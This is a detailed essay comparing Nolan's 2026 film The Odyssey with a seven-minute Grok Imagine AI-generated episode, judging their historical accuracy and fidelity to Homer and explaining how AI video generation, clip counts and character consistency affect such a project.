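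The other helmets loosely copy the Corinthian type, which Greek smiths first made around 700 BC, but are more open at the front to show the actors' faces. Critics online also objected to the crests. Budrovich's colleague Claire Lyons responded by citing a carved stone from Pylos, made before about 1440 BC, on which a warrior grabs his opponent by the crest of his helmet. She is right about crests, but the stone doesn't support the rest of the design. Tales of Times Forgotten objected more to the men's helmets being practically identical, because Greek soldiers supplied their own equipment.

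The harshest review of the costumes is CANE's *The Odyssey (2026) Has a Historical Accuracy Problem (But Not That One)*, by Ilan Davidowitz, who asks for authenticity instead of accuracy. Davidowitz would accept invented armour if it had plenty of bronze, some bone or tusk, large shields and a heavy, expensive outline. Nolan's Trojans wear white, carry small shields and look to Davidowitz like people in foam and plastic. *Troy* (2004) does much better on this test. (It has its own howlers. The archaeologist Eric Cline says he stood up in the cinema and shouted at the coins on a dead man's eyes, some 500 years before coins existed.)

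Davidowitz's model includes the Dendra armour, which was about two centuries old by 1200 BC, so the small shields may be less of a mistake than the review suggests. The shortage of visible bronze would be wrong at any date. Nolan's point about how little we know is also weakest here, because armour is one of the better-documented parts of Mycenaean life. Mirojnick says that real bronze is dark and oxidised, but that describes bronze after 3,000 years in the ground. Polished bronze shines, and Telemachus admires its gleam in Menelaus's hall (*Odyssey* 4.71–73). Several characters wear trousers, which are wrong for every period of ancient Greece because Greeks thought of them as foreign. A goatherd's spurs are wrong for both the Bronze Age and Homer's time.

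Universal's notes say that the hull and rigging of the *Draken*, the modern Viking-style longship that carries Odysseus, matched the research on Mycenaean ships and needed only minor changes. This is the boldest claim in the notes, and it is hard to believe, because Norse builders overlapped their planks and riveted them with iron, and ships like this appeared more than 1,500 years after the poem. Cline said in George Washington University's *Faculty Flicks* (2026) that the Viking boats make "no sense". Lyons was less critical and thought the tall bow and stern were close enough to those of merchant ships in Bronze Age art. The film's marine coordinator gave a better reason for choosing the ship, which was that it could carry actors and crew safely in high seas.

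### The palace, the language and the end of an age

Odysseus's hall is the most Mycenaean part of the film. It has the hearth of a megaron, and its columns taper downwards, as columns do in the art of the period. The throne resembles one from Knossos in Crete, and Penelope weaves on the right kind of upright loom, with weights holding the threads taut. Budrovich was thrilled to recognise cups like those from Late Bronze Age palaces. Someone in the art department had plainly looked at the evidence, although the columns stand in rows along the walls instead of around the hearth.

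Nolan did not try to make the dialogue historically accurate, and no choice of language could have done so. Sharf reports in *Christopher Nolan Says ‘The Odyssey’s’ Modern English Dialogue ‘Was A No-Brainer’* that Nolan wanted words with "emotional not intellectual meaning". British accents and "thee" and "thou" would have been just as anachronistic as modern English. Hauser approves of the film's slang because Homer's poetry was made to be heard and, she thinks, would not have sounded archaic. Her second claim is doubtful because Homeric Greek mixes several dialects with old forms that nobody used in conversation. A film in Homeric Greek would therefore be faithful to the poem but not to how Greeks of any century spoke.

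The film's dialogue is in English, with one odd exception. In an early raid, Odysseus's men question a townsman who speaks Modern Greek, and they need an interpreter even though they are Greek themselves. Tales of Times Forgotten guesses that Nolan meant this as a tribute to the poem's origins.

Nolan cast the rapper Travis Scott as a bard because he sees rap as related to oral poetry, a reasonable comparison. The bard in the opening scene pounds the floor with a staff. Performers on Athenian vases of the 5th century BC hold staffs, but the singer in Odysseus's house plays a lyre (*Odyssey* 1.153–155).

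Scholars disagree most about how Nolan used real history. Odysseus tells Penelope, "Our age of bronze is collapsing," which Cline compared to somebody in the Middle Ages announcing the Renaissance. Cline still thought the line was correct, because drought, famine, disease, earthquakes and invaders were bringing down the palace world. He has reason to favor the film, since he wrote the best-known book on that collapse and is sure Nolan read it. *Nolan's Odyssey 3 the collapse of civilization and the shape of history* (2026) argues that the collapse story has become accepted as truth, and criticizes the film for dramatizing it instead of questioning it.

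The film's twist, that the dreaded Sea Peoples are Greeks, has some support. The broadcaster and author Tristan Hughes told Crow that two names in Egyptian records of the raiders probably stand for Achaeans and Danaans, Homer's words for the Greeks. The match is uncertain because Egyptian scribes recorded one of these groups as circumcised, a practice not known among Greeks. Tales of Times Forgotten objects to every mention of the raiders, because no ancient Greek author refers to them.

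In *Apocalypse Troy*, Nash (2026) points out a subtler reference, to Linear B, in the film's warning that future generations will have only songs to remember "those of us who wrote". Linear B did disappear with the palaces, but Homer shows no knowledge of that loss. Nolan's addition is closer to the archaeology here than the poem is.

### Nolan's story and cast

The film leaves out much of the poem besides the Phaeacians. Odysseus does not trick the Cyclops with the name "Nobody" or get him drunk. The bag of winds and Odysseus's reunion with his father are also missing. Circe lives in a hovel instead of a palace. Nolan's Odysseus plucks his bowstring to warn opponents and spares some of the suitors, whereas Homer's kills them all and then orders the deaths of the slave women who slept with them. McMaster University's *What Christopher Nolan’s The Odyssey reveals about the adaptable nature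 of myth* notes that Odysseus controls the telling of his own story in Homer but has forgotten it in the film.

Nolan did keep the jumps in time, the doubts about Odysseus as a narrator and the sacred duty between hosts and guests. He also deserves more credit for following Homer in the scene where Menelaus describes the inside of the wooden horse to Telemachus, which Tales of Times Forgotten praises as an inventive way to include the description. Homer's Menelaus tells Telemachus about the horse (*Odyssey* 4.271–289), and Telemachus weeps for his father in the same hall (4.113–116). Nolan added the filth and the drowning men.

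Some admirers of the film think comparing it with Homer is beside the point. Wyman, in *Christopher Nolan's Collapsing Worlds*, says faithfulness to the poem has little to do with whether the film works, and romanticon, in *Sing the Legend*, says Nolan "isn't talking to Homer". Both are judging the film's quality, but a film can be very good and still get Homer wrong. Most of the scholars here seem to think Nolan's is an example.

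Nolan told the *Los Angeles Times* that his characters are mythological figures and that he wanted the best and most familiar actors he could get. He did not offer a historical argument for casting Nyong'o as Helen. If "white-armed" is a literal requirement, she does not meet it. But Jon Bernthal, who plays the *xanthos* Menelaus, is dark-haired, and Matt Damon is not an obvious choice for Odysseus, whom Homer calls dark-skinned. Davidowitz, who disliked nearly everything about the costumes, found it telling that the outrage covered only some of the cast. Nyong'o's part is also small, with barely five lines by Tales of Times Forgotten's count.

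### A checklist for any Homeric film

1. What did the filmmakers claim? "Inspired by Homer" commits them to very little, and "historically accurate" commits them to a period.
2. Which century are they showing? If they name none, see whether the armour, ships and buildings could at least have existed together.
3. Could each object have existed then? Start with helmets, metals, ships, trousers and riding gear, where mistakes are easiest to spot.
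4. If an object is too late for the Bronze Age, does Homer mention it? Iron axes are faithful to the poem, but spurs have no such excuse.
5. Do the characters do what they do in the poem, for the same reasons, and does Odysseus still tell his own adventures?
6. Do the gods and monsters resemble anything in the text or in ancient art? Archaeology can't settle much more than that.
7. Does the critic apply Homer's physical descriptions to everyone? Anyone who insists on Helen's white arms should also ask about Menelaus's hair and Odysseus's skin.

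## How the first episode was made

In its post of 23 October, the Grok Imagine account credited two collaborators, the production company Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker. It also invited viewers to ask for a walkthrough of the production, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). No walkthrough seems to have followed, and neither SpaceXAI nor Wonder Studios answered when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked for comment. SpaceXAI has published this kind of thing before. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), a product announcement under the company's old name, includes a behind-the-scenes video about David Thompson's *Odyssey* trailer. (It gives Thompson's account name as Heavy Pulp, so both of the June trailers came from the same source.)

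In *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*, Loupia (2026) comes closest to describing the method, writing that Walker and Wonder Studios edited the seven minutes from footage that Grok Imagine had generated. That fits the more lenient reading of Musk's pledge, in which people direct and edit while his software generates the footage.

Nobody has said who wrote the script, which translation of Homer it used, or whether a chatbot helped write it. The voices could have come from Grok Imagine, another company's software or actors. The composer, the editing software, the number of clips, the budget and the time spent are also unknown.

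### Wonder Studios and Dev Walker

Xavier Collins and Justin Hackney launched Wonder Studios in Britain in April 2025. Collins had been an executive at the delivery company Deliveroo and the car-sharing company Turo, and Hackney had been a creative director at ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech, according to IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation. The studio started with $3 million. Sifted's *ElevenLabs, OpenAI and DeepMind angels back startup that makes films with AI* (2025) lists among the early investors a co-founder of ElevenLabs, a design lead at Google DeepMind and OpenAI's head of startups. The OpenAI investor is surprising for a Musk project, because Musk has been fighting with OpenAI for years. A later round raised $12 million, partly from Adobe's investment arm, according to Maginative's *Wonder Studios Raises $12M to Build AI Production Company*.

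The founders want Wonder to become the "A24 of AI production", after the American company known for distinctive independent films. Blackbird, an Australian venture capital firm with a financial interest in the studio as an investor, says Wonder can produce premium work at a fraction of the usual cost and time. Wonder takes commissions from brands, broadcasters and musicians, develops stories with other creators, and makes its own films. Its best-known commission is an AI music video for the singer Lewis Capaldi. Episode 1 looks like a commission too, because SpaceXAI's account released it, but neither company has said who paid.

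Wonder has usually combined several companies' tools. For *Beyond the Loop*, its series of four ten-minute films, ElevenLabs provided the voices and the company fal provided a way to adapt AI models to particular material, according to World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout*. If the studio worked this way on Episode 1, "made by Grok Imagine" would apply to the pictures but possibly not the sound.

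Walker is a musician and experimental filmmaker who makes surreal short videos under the name Glumlot. One of them, *The Everhalls*, spread widely on social media at the start of December. In it, figures in orange robes emerge from a giant head to guide a lost wizard, in the bright colours of 1970s science fiction. *The bizarre true story behind that trippy AI film* (Phillipson, 2026) quotes an interview from earlier in the year, in which Walker said that most of his videos come from his dreams and experiences. He had meant Glumlot to be a music project until AI "derailed that plan in the most beautiful way possible". The profile came out nearly six weeks after Episode 1 and does not mention it.

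Walker was a surprising choice for a film that Musk had promised would be historically accurate. A dream wizard's crown has no correct design, and it may even help if the crown changes between shots, but a Mycenaean helmet gives a director much less freedom. Walker's skill with giant heads might suit the Cyclops, though. Musk already had a willing studio in Heavy Pulp, and nobody has explained why Walker and Wonder made the first episode instead.

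### From a prompt to a scene

A video generator learns from a huge number of videos which pictures go with which words, and how people, water and cloth tend to move. Most current generators start from random visual noise and remove it in many small steps. The user's written description, called a prompt, steers each step until a series of frames appears. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt normally gives a different clip each time. xAI's announcements describe Grok Imagine's features but not its internal design, so it may differ in the details.

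To create a shot of Odysseus stringing his bow, a director would usually start by making still pictures of the man, the hall and the bow. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI released a new image model in August with more precise editing. A tool like that should let the director correct the shape of the bow without remaking the whole picture.

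The director then writes a prompt describing the action and camera movement, and decides how the stills should guide the clip. A starting image becomes the first frame, which the model then animates. A reference image affects what appears in the clip without fixing the first frame, according to xAI's developer documentation. Two of the company's code samples each combine a picture of a helmet with a prompt for a battlefield with drifting embers and the helmet's crest stirring in the wind. The June sample uses the picture as the first frame, while the July sample uses it as a reference, so the helmet can appear at any point and from any angle. If a user supplies only text, the tool makes a still first and then animates it.

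The user chooses the clip's length, shape and resolution, sends the request, and waits for the company's computers to return the finished clip. The model generates speech, sound effects and background noise in the same pass as the picture.

Somebody then has to watch the result for errors, such as a bow that bends the wrong way. To fix one, the director can run the prompt again, rewrite it, or change part of the clip with a written instruction (the documentation's example is giving a woman a silver necklace). If the shot is good but too short, xAI's tools can extend it from its last frame.

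Finally, an editor picks the best attempts, trims each one to the seconds that work, puts them in order, and evens out the colour and sound. Editing also sets the pace and can hide many errors. If Odysseus's hand melts into the bow four seconds into a clip, the editor can still use the first three seconds.

### What Grok Imagine could do by October

SpaceXAI released Grok Imagine in 2025, and by version 0.9, late that year, it could make video with sound, according to IBTimes UK. Version 1.0, released in early 2026, made clips of up to 10 seconds in the chatbot, or 15 seconds through the interface for programmers, in 720p, the lower of the two common high-definition resolutions. In March OpenAI dropped its video product Sora, and Musk said his company was "doubling down", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).

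The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5 with image-to-video generation at 720p resolution* reported that version 1.5 first appeared as a preview that turned a still picture into a short clip. It became generally available on 16 June. xAI said that movement held together better and speech was clearer. A faster variant produced six seconds of 720p video in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the previous model. Version 1.5 still required a starting image at this stage, so Thompson must have begun every shot of his trailer from a still.

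The most useful change for a long film came on 31 July, ten days after Musk's pledge. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) announced that users could supply up to seven reference images for a clip, each fixing one thing such as a face or a location, along with a recording to keep a character's voice the same. The update also raised the resolution to 1080p. xAI's undated developer documentation, which is presumably later, allows 14 images and three voices, and lets users fix exact frames at the start, middle or end of a clip. It is unclear whether Walker had those extra features in time for Episode 1.

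The maximum clip length stayed at 15 seconds, against about three minutes for one load of Nolan's IMAX film.

Soon after Episode 1 came out, the company cut most of the team behind Grok Imagine. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported in November that about 60 people had lost their jobs within a week. A few staff remain to keep the tool running, and the company is moving resources to coding tools and an AI agent, according to TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*. The tool is still open to the public, and on 14 November its team announced that it had moved image and video creation into the main Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). Walker and Wonder could therefore keep using the current version, but a much better one probably won't arrive before the end of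 the year.

### How many clips a film needs

Each clip can be at most 15 seconds long, so seven minutes of video needs at least 28 clips, and in practice it needs more. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Is Now Available*, a notice from AdGreetz, an advertising software company that offers the model to its customers, recommends 5 to 8 seconds for the most stable results. The table shows the minimum count and a more realistic one based on six-second clips. It also shows how many attempts each would take if half were usable, which is an assumed rate.

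| Running time | 15-second clips | Attempts, if half are usable | 6-second clips | Attempts, if half are usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28 | 56 | 70 | 140 |
| 40 minutes | 160 | 320 | 400 | 800 |
| 90 minutes | 360 | 720 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 3 hours | 720 | 1,440 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

Assuming that half of the generated clips are usable is probably too optimistic. The director Kévin Mendiboure needed 3,229 generations and 242 hours to make a short film called *Catacombs*, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). If half of those had been usable five-second clips, he would have had more than two hours of film. The Academy defines a short as 40 minutes at most, and even a film of that length would have used only about 15% of all the footage he generated. Some of his generations may have been still pictures, so the true rate for video could be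 higher. At 15%, a three-hour film would take 4,800 attempts at full-length clips.

Generating 4,800 clips of 15 seconds would cost about $5,000 at version 1.0's price, which was $4.20 per minute of video according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Even if version 1.5 at full resolution costs several times more, the total would be far less than the $3 million that Nolan's production spent on film stock alone. The labour also looks manageable in the more than five months Musk gave himself. Mendiboure averaged about four and a half minutes of work per generation, and at that pace one person could get through 4,800 in roughly nine weeks of full-time work.

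Filmmakers also normally discard most of their footage. Nolan shot two million feet of IMAX film, or about 100 hours, and kept roughly 3% of it. But a generated Odysseus's face may change between takes, unlike Matt Damon's.

### Keeping Odysseus the same person

Filmmakers who use AI use the term "character consistency" for the problem of keeping a character's face, body and clothes the same from one clip to the next. Grok Imagine makes each clip separately and uses nothing from earlier clips unless the user supplies it. The same prompt for a bearded king in a worn cloak can therefore produce a different man each time.

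Keeping a character's appearance consistent is much harder in a longer film. Suppose, for illustration, that every clip shows Odysseus and has a 99% chance of keeping him recognisable. The chance that every clip succeeds is about 75% for a seven-minute episode of 28 clips, 20% for a 40-minute film of 160 clips, and below 0.1% for a three-hour film of 720 clips. The director can replace the failures, but somebody has to notice them first, and slight changes are easy to miss when two clips are an hour apart. Penelope, the ship and the hall have to stay consistent too.

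Homer's story adds a difficulty because Odysseus's appearance keeps changing. He crawls ashore naked and crusted with salt, Athena makes him handsome for the Phaeacians, and later she turns him into an old beggar. Each version needs its own reference pictures, and all the versions have to look like the same man.

Reference images are the main way to keep characters consistent. xAI says that a picture and a voice recording together give a character the same face and voice in every scene, though this probably holds better for a quiet conversation than for a battle. The July version also allowed only seven reference images. The archery contest would need all seven for Odysseus, Telemachus, the swineherd Eumaeus, the suitors Antinous and Eurymachus, the bow and the hall, leaving none for the other 106 suitors. A limit of fourteen would help, but it would still be too low to include every suitor.

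Continuing a clip from its last frame keeps the light and setting steady, but if Odysseus has his back turned in that frame, the model has no face to copy. Another method, called LoRA, trains a small addition to the model on many pictures of one character. Wonder had access to LoRA through fal on *Beyond the Loop*, but nobody has said whether the studio used anything similar for this episode.

Regeneration and editing deal with many of the remaining problems. The director can regenerate a shot until the face is right, and the editor can use only its best seconds or cut to the sea, a helmet or the back of a head. The shots in Thompson's trailer lasted three or four seconds, which gave viewers little time to study anyone. However, one viewer of Episode 1 complained that the frequent cuts made it obvious where one prompt ended and the next began.

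## The first episode checked against the promise

Episode 1 lasts a little over seven minutes, and nearly everything reviewers describe in it happens about twenty years before the *Odyssey* begins. It shows how Odysseus came to leave home for the war, a story Homer mostly leaves out.

### From Ithaca to Troy

The episode opens with a narrator giving a backstory that Anthony Ha, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, felt went on forever. Ha's description appeared in Ukrainian in Сизов (2026), *Grok випускає перші сім хвилин своєї «Одіссеї», згенерованої штучним інтелектом*. Ha expected anyone to recognize the narrator's type of British accent from the Hollywood epics and fantasy games of the past 25 years. Bearded characters then appear one after another, each calling out a clumsy line. Ha wrote that even "Our age of bronze is collapsing" from Nolan's film sounds like Shakespeare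 next to these lines.

Il Post's *L'Odissea di Musk non convince nemmeno il suo chatbot* (2026) gives the plot. Odysseus tries to get out of going to war, somebody threatens his son Telemachus, and Penelope starts to weave.

The threat almost certainly comes from a legend about how the Greeks recruited Odysseus. When they came to fetch him, he pretended to be mad, and in one version he yoked a horse and an ox together and began to plough. A Greek called Palamedes put the baby Telemachus in front of the plough. Odysseus gave up the pretence and had to go to Troy.

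According to GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy*, the episode also covers the voyage out and includes a battle that "might send you to sleep". It isn't clear where the battle takes place or who is fighting.

In *Πανωλεθρία για την «Οδύσσεια» του Elon Musk με AI*, Amprazis (2026) complained that the video shows events from the *Iliad* instead of the *Odyssey*. He is right that it isn't the *Odyssey*, but the events aren't from the *Iliad* either. The *Iliad* covers a few weeks in the last year of the siege and shows neither the recruitment nor the voyage. Both were part of the *Cypria*, a lost epic about the origins of the war. A surviving ancient summary of it includes the feigned madness and the threat to Telemachus.

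### What works and what doesn't

The sea and the scenery came out best. Ha had expected something uglier and thought that at moments the men could pass for real actors sailing on a real sea. In *Grok's AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, Vargas (2026) also credited Grok Imagine for its ancient landscapes.

The people are much less convincing. Il Post cites Erik Kain, a critic at *Forbes*, who found single images almost believable until the characters moved or spoke. 环球网's *马斯克分享AI版《奥德赛》首集，AI视频常见问题集中显现* (2026) repeats a more specific list from Mashable: the teeth are too perfect, the hair moves almost like water, and the skin is oddly blurred. The backgrounds have something like "pop-in", a video-game fault in which surface detail appears a moment late.

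Vargas also called the faces interchangeable. This is nearly the reverse of the usual problem with character consistency, in which one man looks like several. None of these reviewers complained that Odysseus's face changes between shots. The team may have kept it steady, but a viewer who can't tell the bearded men apart would have trouble noticing a change.

As storytelling, the episode lost even its more patient viewers. *Elon Musk Grok Imagine Odyssey release seven minutes of Episode 1* (Cole, 2026) quotes Ha, who was "listlessly checking how much time I had left" before the halfway point. According to Il Post, the film and television site The A.V. Club described it as more like a trailer than an episode. The comparison is useful because a trailer can rely on short shots, a voice-over and single lines of dialogue, whereas an episode has to build scenes out of them.

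Much of the public reaction was less specific. Euronews' *'Pure garbage'* (2026) collected insults from X, and GamesRadar+ quoted commenters who called the episode "soulless" and "terrible." But Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users saw it as a step forward for AI video.

### The deadline

Musk has until the end of 31 December 2026, so on 5 December he had not missed the deadline. He had 26 days left.

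No second episode or full film seems to have come out by then. On 27 October, Il Post reported that nobody had announced dates for more episodes. On 2 November, TechRadar's *Elon Musk's answer to Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* was still discussing the first seven minutes. SpaceXAI has since cut its Grok Imagine team, which makes a late rush of releases less likely.

At least one other Grok *Odyssey* exists, and it should not count as a later episode. On 17 August X opened a competition for scenes from the poem made with Grok Imagine, with prizes of $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000. The top prize went to a film with a three-eyed Cyclops and some obvious physical mistakes, according to TechRadar's *Grok Imagine just awarded $100k to a filmmaker for creating The Odyssey*.

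Giving Polyphemus three eyes is more defensible than it sounds, because Homer never states how many eyes the Cyclops has, and a Roman mosaic at the Villa Romana del Casale in Sicily shows him with three. But three eyes don't fit the plot, in which Odysseus blinds him with one stake.

### The length

Under the Academy's rules, a feature film must run longer than 40 minutes. Seven minutes is about a sixth of that, and 4% of the running time of Nolan's film.

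Musk could still reach feature length by adding episodes. Six episodes of this length would run just over 42 minutes, so SpaceXAI would need to release five more by the end of the year, or about one every five days. To reach 90 minutes, it would need twelve more instead of five, or roughly one every two days. Episode 1 came out 94 days after Musk made the pledge on 21 July.

The story is even further from finished than the running time suggests. After seven minutes Odysseus is still on his way to the war or has only just arrived, and the siege and the whole *Odyssey* are still to come. Five more episodes at this pace would meet the Academy's definition but would hardly be long enough to cover the Cyclops, Circe, the Sirens, Scylla and the suitors.

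SpaceXAI has also changed how it describes the project. Musk promised a "movie", but the announcement on 23 October, which bdnews24.com's *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated 'Odyssey'* (2026) reproduces in full, calls the video "Episode 1 of our Odyssey series". Loupia reported that Musk then shared it himself. Neither he nor the company seems to have explained whether the series replaces the film or whether the episodes will eventually be joined into one. A film made that way may not be very good, since Ha thought even another seven minutes would be hard to sit through, let alone a feature.

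### Grok Imagine's share of the work

The announcement says "made with Grok Imagine", a weaker claim than Musk's "Grok Imagine will make". If Musk meant that the software would work alone, the credits for Wonder Studios and Walker rule that out, at least for this episode.

The episode probably passes on the fairer reading, which allows for a human crew. Loupia's headline describes it as 100% AI-generated, and no reviewer reports any filmed footage. It is less clear whether the sound was also generated. Grok Imagine can generate voices, which would fit the stilted delivery that GamesRadar+ describes, but human actors can sound stilted too. SpaceXAI could settle this by publishing the breakdown it offered in the announcement.

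The human crew's involvement also affects who deserves blame for the mistakes. A generator given only a vague request for ancient warriors tends to produce whatever was common in its training videos, which probably contained far more medieval fantasy than Mycenaean archaeology. But the July version of Grok Imagine accepted reference pictures, so the crew could have given it a photograph of a Greek vase or a Mycenaean fresco and discarded any shot that didn't match. If the costumes are wrong, the crew either didn't check them or didn't think they mattered enough to redo.

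### Historical accuracy

The announcement does not repeat the words "historically accurate". It also does not name a period, so the episode cannot be checked against a single century. It can be checked only against the minimum standard, which rules out only glaring anachronisms.

The episode's clothing appears to fail that test. Il Post found medieval tunics and late Roman cloaks. The cloaks would be about 1,500 years too late for the Trojan War and about 1,000 years too late for Homer, and the tunics would be later still.

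This finding is less certain than it looks, because Il Post mentions the errors in half a sentence and does not say who wears these clothes or what is wrong with the cut. Homer's men do wear tunics and cloaks, and he describes what Odysseus wore on this voyage. In Book 19, the disguised Odysseus tells Penelope that he once met her husband on the way to Troy, dressed in a thick purple cloak and a shining tunic as fine as the skin of an onion (*Odyssey* 19.225–235). The cloak had a gold brooch showing a dog with a fawn in its paws. The crew could have used those lines in a prompt, but none of the reviews describes Odysseus's clothes closely enough to show whether it did.

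Il Post's other complaint, that the setting looks more like Scotland than Greece, is weaker. Athena describes Ithaca as rough, wooded and never short of rain (13.242–247), which would also fit parts of Scotland. A green hillside under a grey sky is consistent with that description, though a particular plant or building could be wrong. Nolan also shot some of his film in Scotland.

The reviews don't give enough detail to judge whether the armour, ships or buildings in Episode 1 are historically accurate. Den of Geek criticised the Roman-style armour in the July clip, but none of these reviews reports it in the episode. Ha praises how real the scenes at sea look, but a ship can look real and still belong to the wrong millennium, as Nolan's Viking-style longship does.

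#### The faces

Il Post reports that all the characters are white. Musk probably had this in mind when he promised accuracy, but it does not make the episode accurate, because legendary characters can only be checked against Homer's descriptions.

By that standard, an all-white cast is a problem for this voyage. Just after describing the cloak, Odysseus mentions the herald who was travelling with him, the dark-skinned Eurybates (19.244–248). A film about the journey to Troy with an all-white cast has to either leave him out or give him the wrong appearance. Leaving out a minor character is hardly a serious fault in a seven-minute episode. But Musk's supporters can't claim that the casting follows Homer more strictly than Nolan's does and then ignore the one companion whose looks Homer describes in detail. None of these accounts of the episode mentions Helen.

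In its piece on Nolan's film, the University at Buffalo says earlier films filled Odysseus's world with people who looked like Vikings and Norsemen. Bearded white men in a landscape like Scotland would fit that description.

Mashable's complaint about perfect teeth is also partly about historical accuracy, since few Bronze Age adults could have had them. But Nolan's cast has them too, as do the actors in nearly every film set in the ancient world.

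#### The language

An X user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez asked why the characters speak English if the film is supposed to be historically correct. Ha made a similar point about the lack of ancient Greek. The complaint is true, but it applies to both versions. The Grok episode has a British narrator, and Nolan's characters, including an American Odysseus, also speak modern English.

English should not count as a failure, because Musk's pledge did not mention language. There is still a reason to be a little harder on him, because he made the pledge during a conversation about Mel Gibson and a film in Homeric Greek, and some of his followers may have expected one. A generated cast would also not have to learn lines in Greek, although it's unclear whether Grok Imagine can pronounce the ancient language.

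#### Grok's opinion

A journalist at *Wired* asked Grok whether the episode was historically accurate, and it said no. Il Post used this answer for its headline, but it is poor evidence. Although Il Post describes Grok as the AI that made the episode, the chatbot that answered does not generate the video, and nothing suggests that it had studied the costumes. The costumes themselves are better evidence that the episode is inaccurate.

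#### The same test for Nolan

Nolan's film would fail the minimum standard too, because it has trousers and spurs. But Claire Lyons of the Getty Villa told Migdol and Suaya that literal fidelity to the evidence for ancient clothes and armour is "beside the point". Nolan can use that defence because he claimed only informed speculation. Walker could have used it too if Musk had asked him for a dreamlike *Odyssey*, but Musk himself promised an accurate one.

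### True to the art of Homer

Homer begins the *Odyssey* by asking the Muse to tell him about a man who wandered far after sacking Troy. By line 15 the other survivors are home, and Calypso is holding Odysseus on her island. The gods discuss what to do about him, and Athena flies down to Ithaca, where the suitors are consuming his property. Homer doesn't explain right away how things got this bad, so a listener has to work it out.

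Episode 1 begins with a narrator's explanation. The poem has a narrator too, but Homer usually holds back a piece of the past until it matters to the present action. In Book 19, an old nurse is washing a beggar's feet when she feels a scar and realises that he is Odysseus. Homer interrupts the scene there, with her hand on his leg, and spends more than seventy lines on the boar hunt that gave him the scar. If he had told that story at the start, the audience would not yet have known why the scar mattered.

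Ancient critics admired Homer for not telling the whole story. Horace, the Roman poet, praised him for not starting the Trojan War from the egg that Helen hatched from and for hurrying the listener into the middle of events. In the *Poetics*, Aristotle praises Homer for leaving out parts of Odysseus's life that did not belong to the plot, including his pretended madness when the Greeks were gathering for war. If Episode 1 tells that story, as Il Post's description strongly suggests, it opens with an event that Aristotle praised Homer for omitting.

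Some of the content still fits the poem. Odysseus was reluctant to go to Troy in Homer too, where Agamemnon's ghost remembers how hard it was to persuade him (24.115–119). The threat to Telemachus comes from elsewhere in ancient Greek tradition, and it gives Odysseus a good reason to go.

Penelope's weaving is harder to excuse. In Homer, she promises the suitors that she will choose a husband when she finishes a shroud for Odysseus's father, and every night she secretly undoes the day's work (2.93–110). She starts at least sixteen years after Odysseus leaves. Il Post lists the weaving among the events before the war, when there were no suitors to deceive. Il Post may have simplified the order of events, or the episode may jump forward briefly. Penelope could also just be weaving, as women in Homer often do.

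The dialogue seems far from Homer's. About two-thirds of the *Odyssey* is direct speech, and its characters persuade, flatter and lie to each other at length. Ha describes a long voice-over followed by single lines from a string of bearded men. The gods are talking by line 32 of the poem. None of the accounts of the episode mentions a god, though the episode may still include them.

Walker has already opened the series differently from Homer, and later episodes can't change that. They might still use flashbacks or let Odysseus tell his own adventures, which would improve the series. A defender of the episode could point out that most viewers don't know the legend and need some introduction, and that Nolan rearranged the story too.

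### The state of each promise

| Part of the pledge | Evidence | Finding on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready before the end of the year | One episode on 23 October; no sign of another, or of a full film | Still open until 31 December, but unlikely |
| A full-length movie | A little over seven minutes, described as part of a series | Not met so far; at least five more episodes needed to pass 40 minutes, twelve to reach 90 |
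| Made by Grok Imagine | Generated footage, with a human director and studio; source of the sound unknown | Probably met for the pictures; not met if Musk meant without a crew |
| Historically accurate | Il Post reports medieval tunics and late Roman cloaks; too little detail on armour, ships and buildings; English does not count against it | Probably failed on clothing; no finding on the rest |
| True to the art of Homer | Starts with narrated backstory from before the war; Odysseus's reluctance is in Homer, but the threat to Telemachus isn't | Not met in the way the story opens; later episodes could improve the rest |

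## The contest between AI and human filmmakers

Critics judged Episode 1 of the Grok *Odyssey* largely on whether it was better than Nolan's film, though Musk's pledge hadn't said it would be. In *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan* (TechRadar, 2 November), Eric Hal Schwartz argued that Musk had instead shown why human filmmakers matter. Musk had invited the comparison by claiming that AI video would challenge Hollywood, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out in *Fortune* on 27 October.

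### The critics' case

The most detailed review is Anthony Ha's, which TechCrunch had published by 25 October. 凤凰网's *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026) retold it in Chinese, and other outlets did the same in Ukrainian and English, so several of the bad reviews in circulation are retellings of Ha's.

Ha was kinder about the visuals than most, and found the episode more impressive than other videos Musk had posted recently. According to 凤凰网, he thought it lacked artistry, inspiration and human feeling. It had no momentum and gave him no reason to care about its characters, whereas Nolan's film had held his attention for nearly three hours. His complaint is mainly about storytelling, and Quiroz-Gutierrez likewise described a "stubborn chasm" between Silicon Valley's bravado and narrative craft.

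Vargas, on 26 October, put more of the blame on the technology. He thought the robotic performances showed what AI filmmaking "still can't fake", where "still" leaves open the possibility that it eventually will. The same day, Bradley Russell of GamesRadar+ wasn't sure the episode counted as "footage", and he ended by directing readers to the year's "(real) films". That last phrase is more a joke than an argument, because it assumes that an AI film isn't a real one.

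Schwartz's objection was partly moral. He wanted filmmaking left to people who care about telling stories, not people pursuing "petty bigotries". This is a fair criticism of Musk's motives, but it has little bearing on what AI can do. Someone with better motives could use the same software, and Musk could have pursued his own in a conventional film with Mel Gibson.

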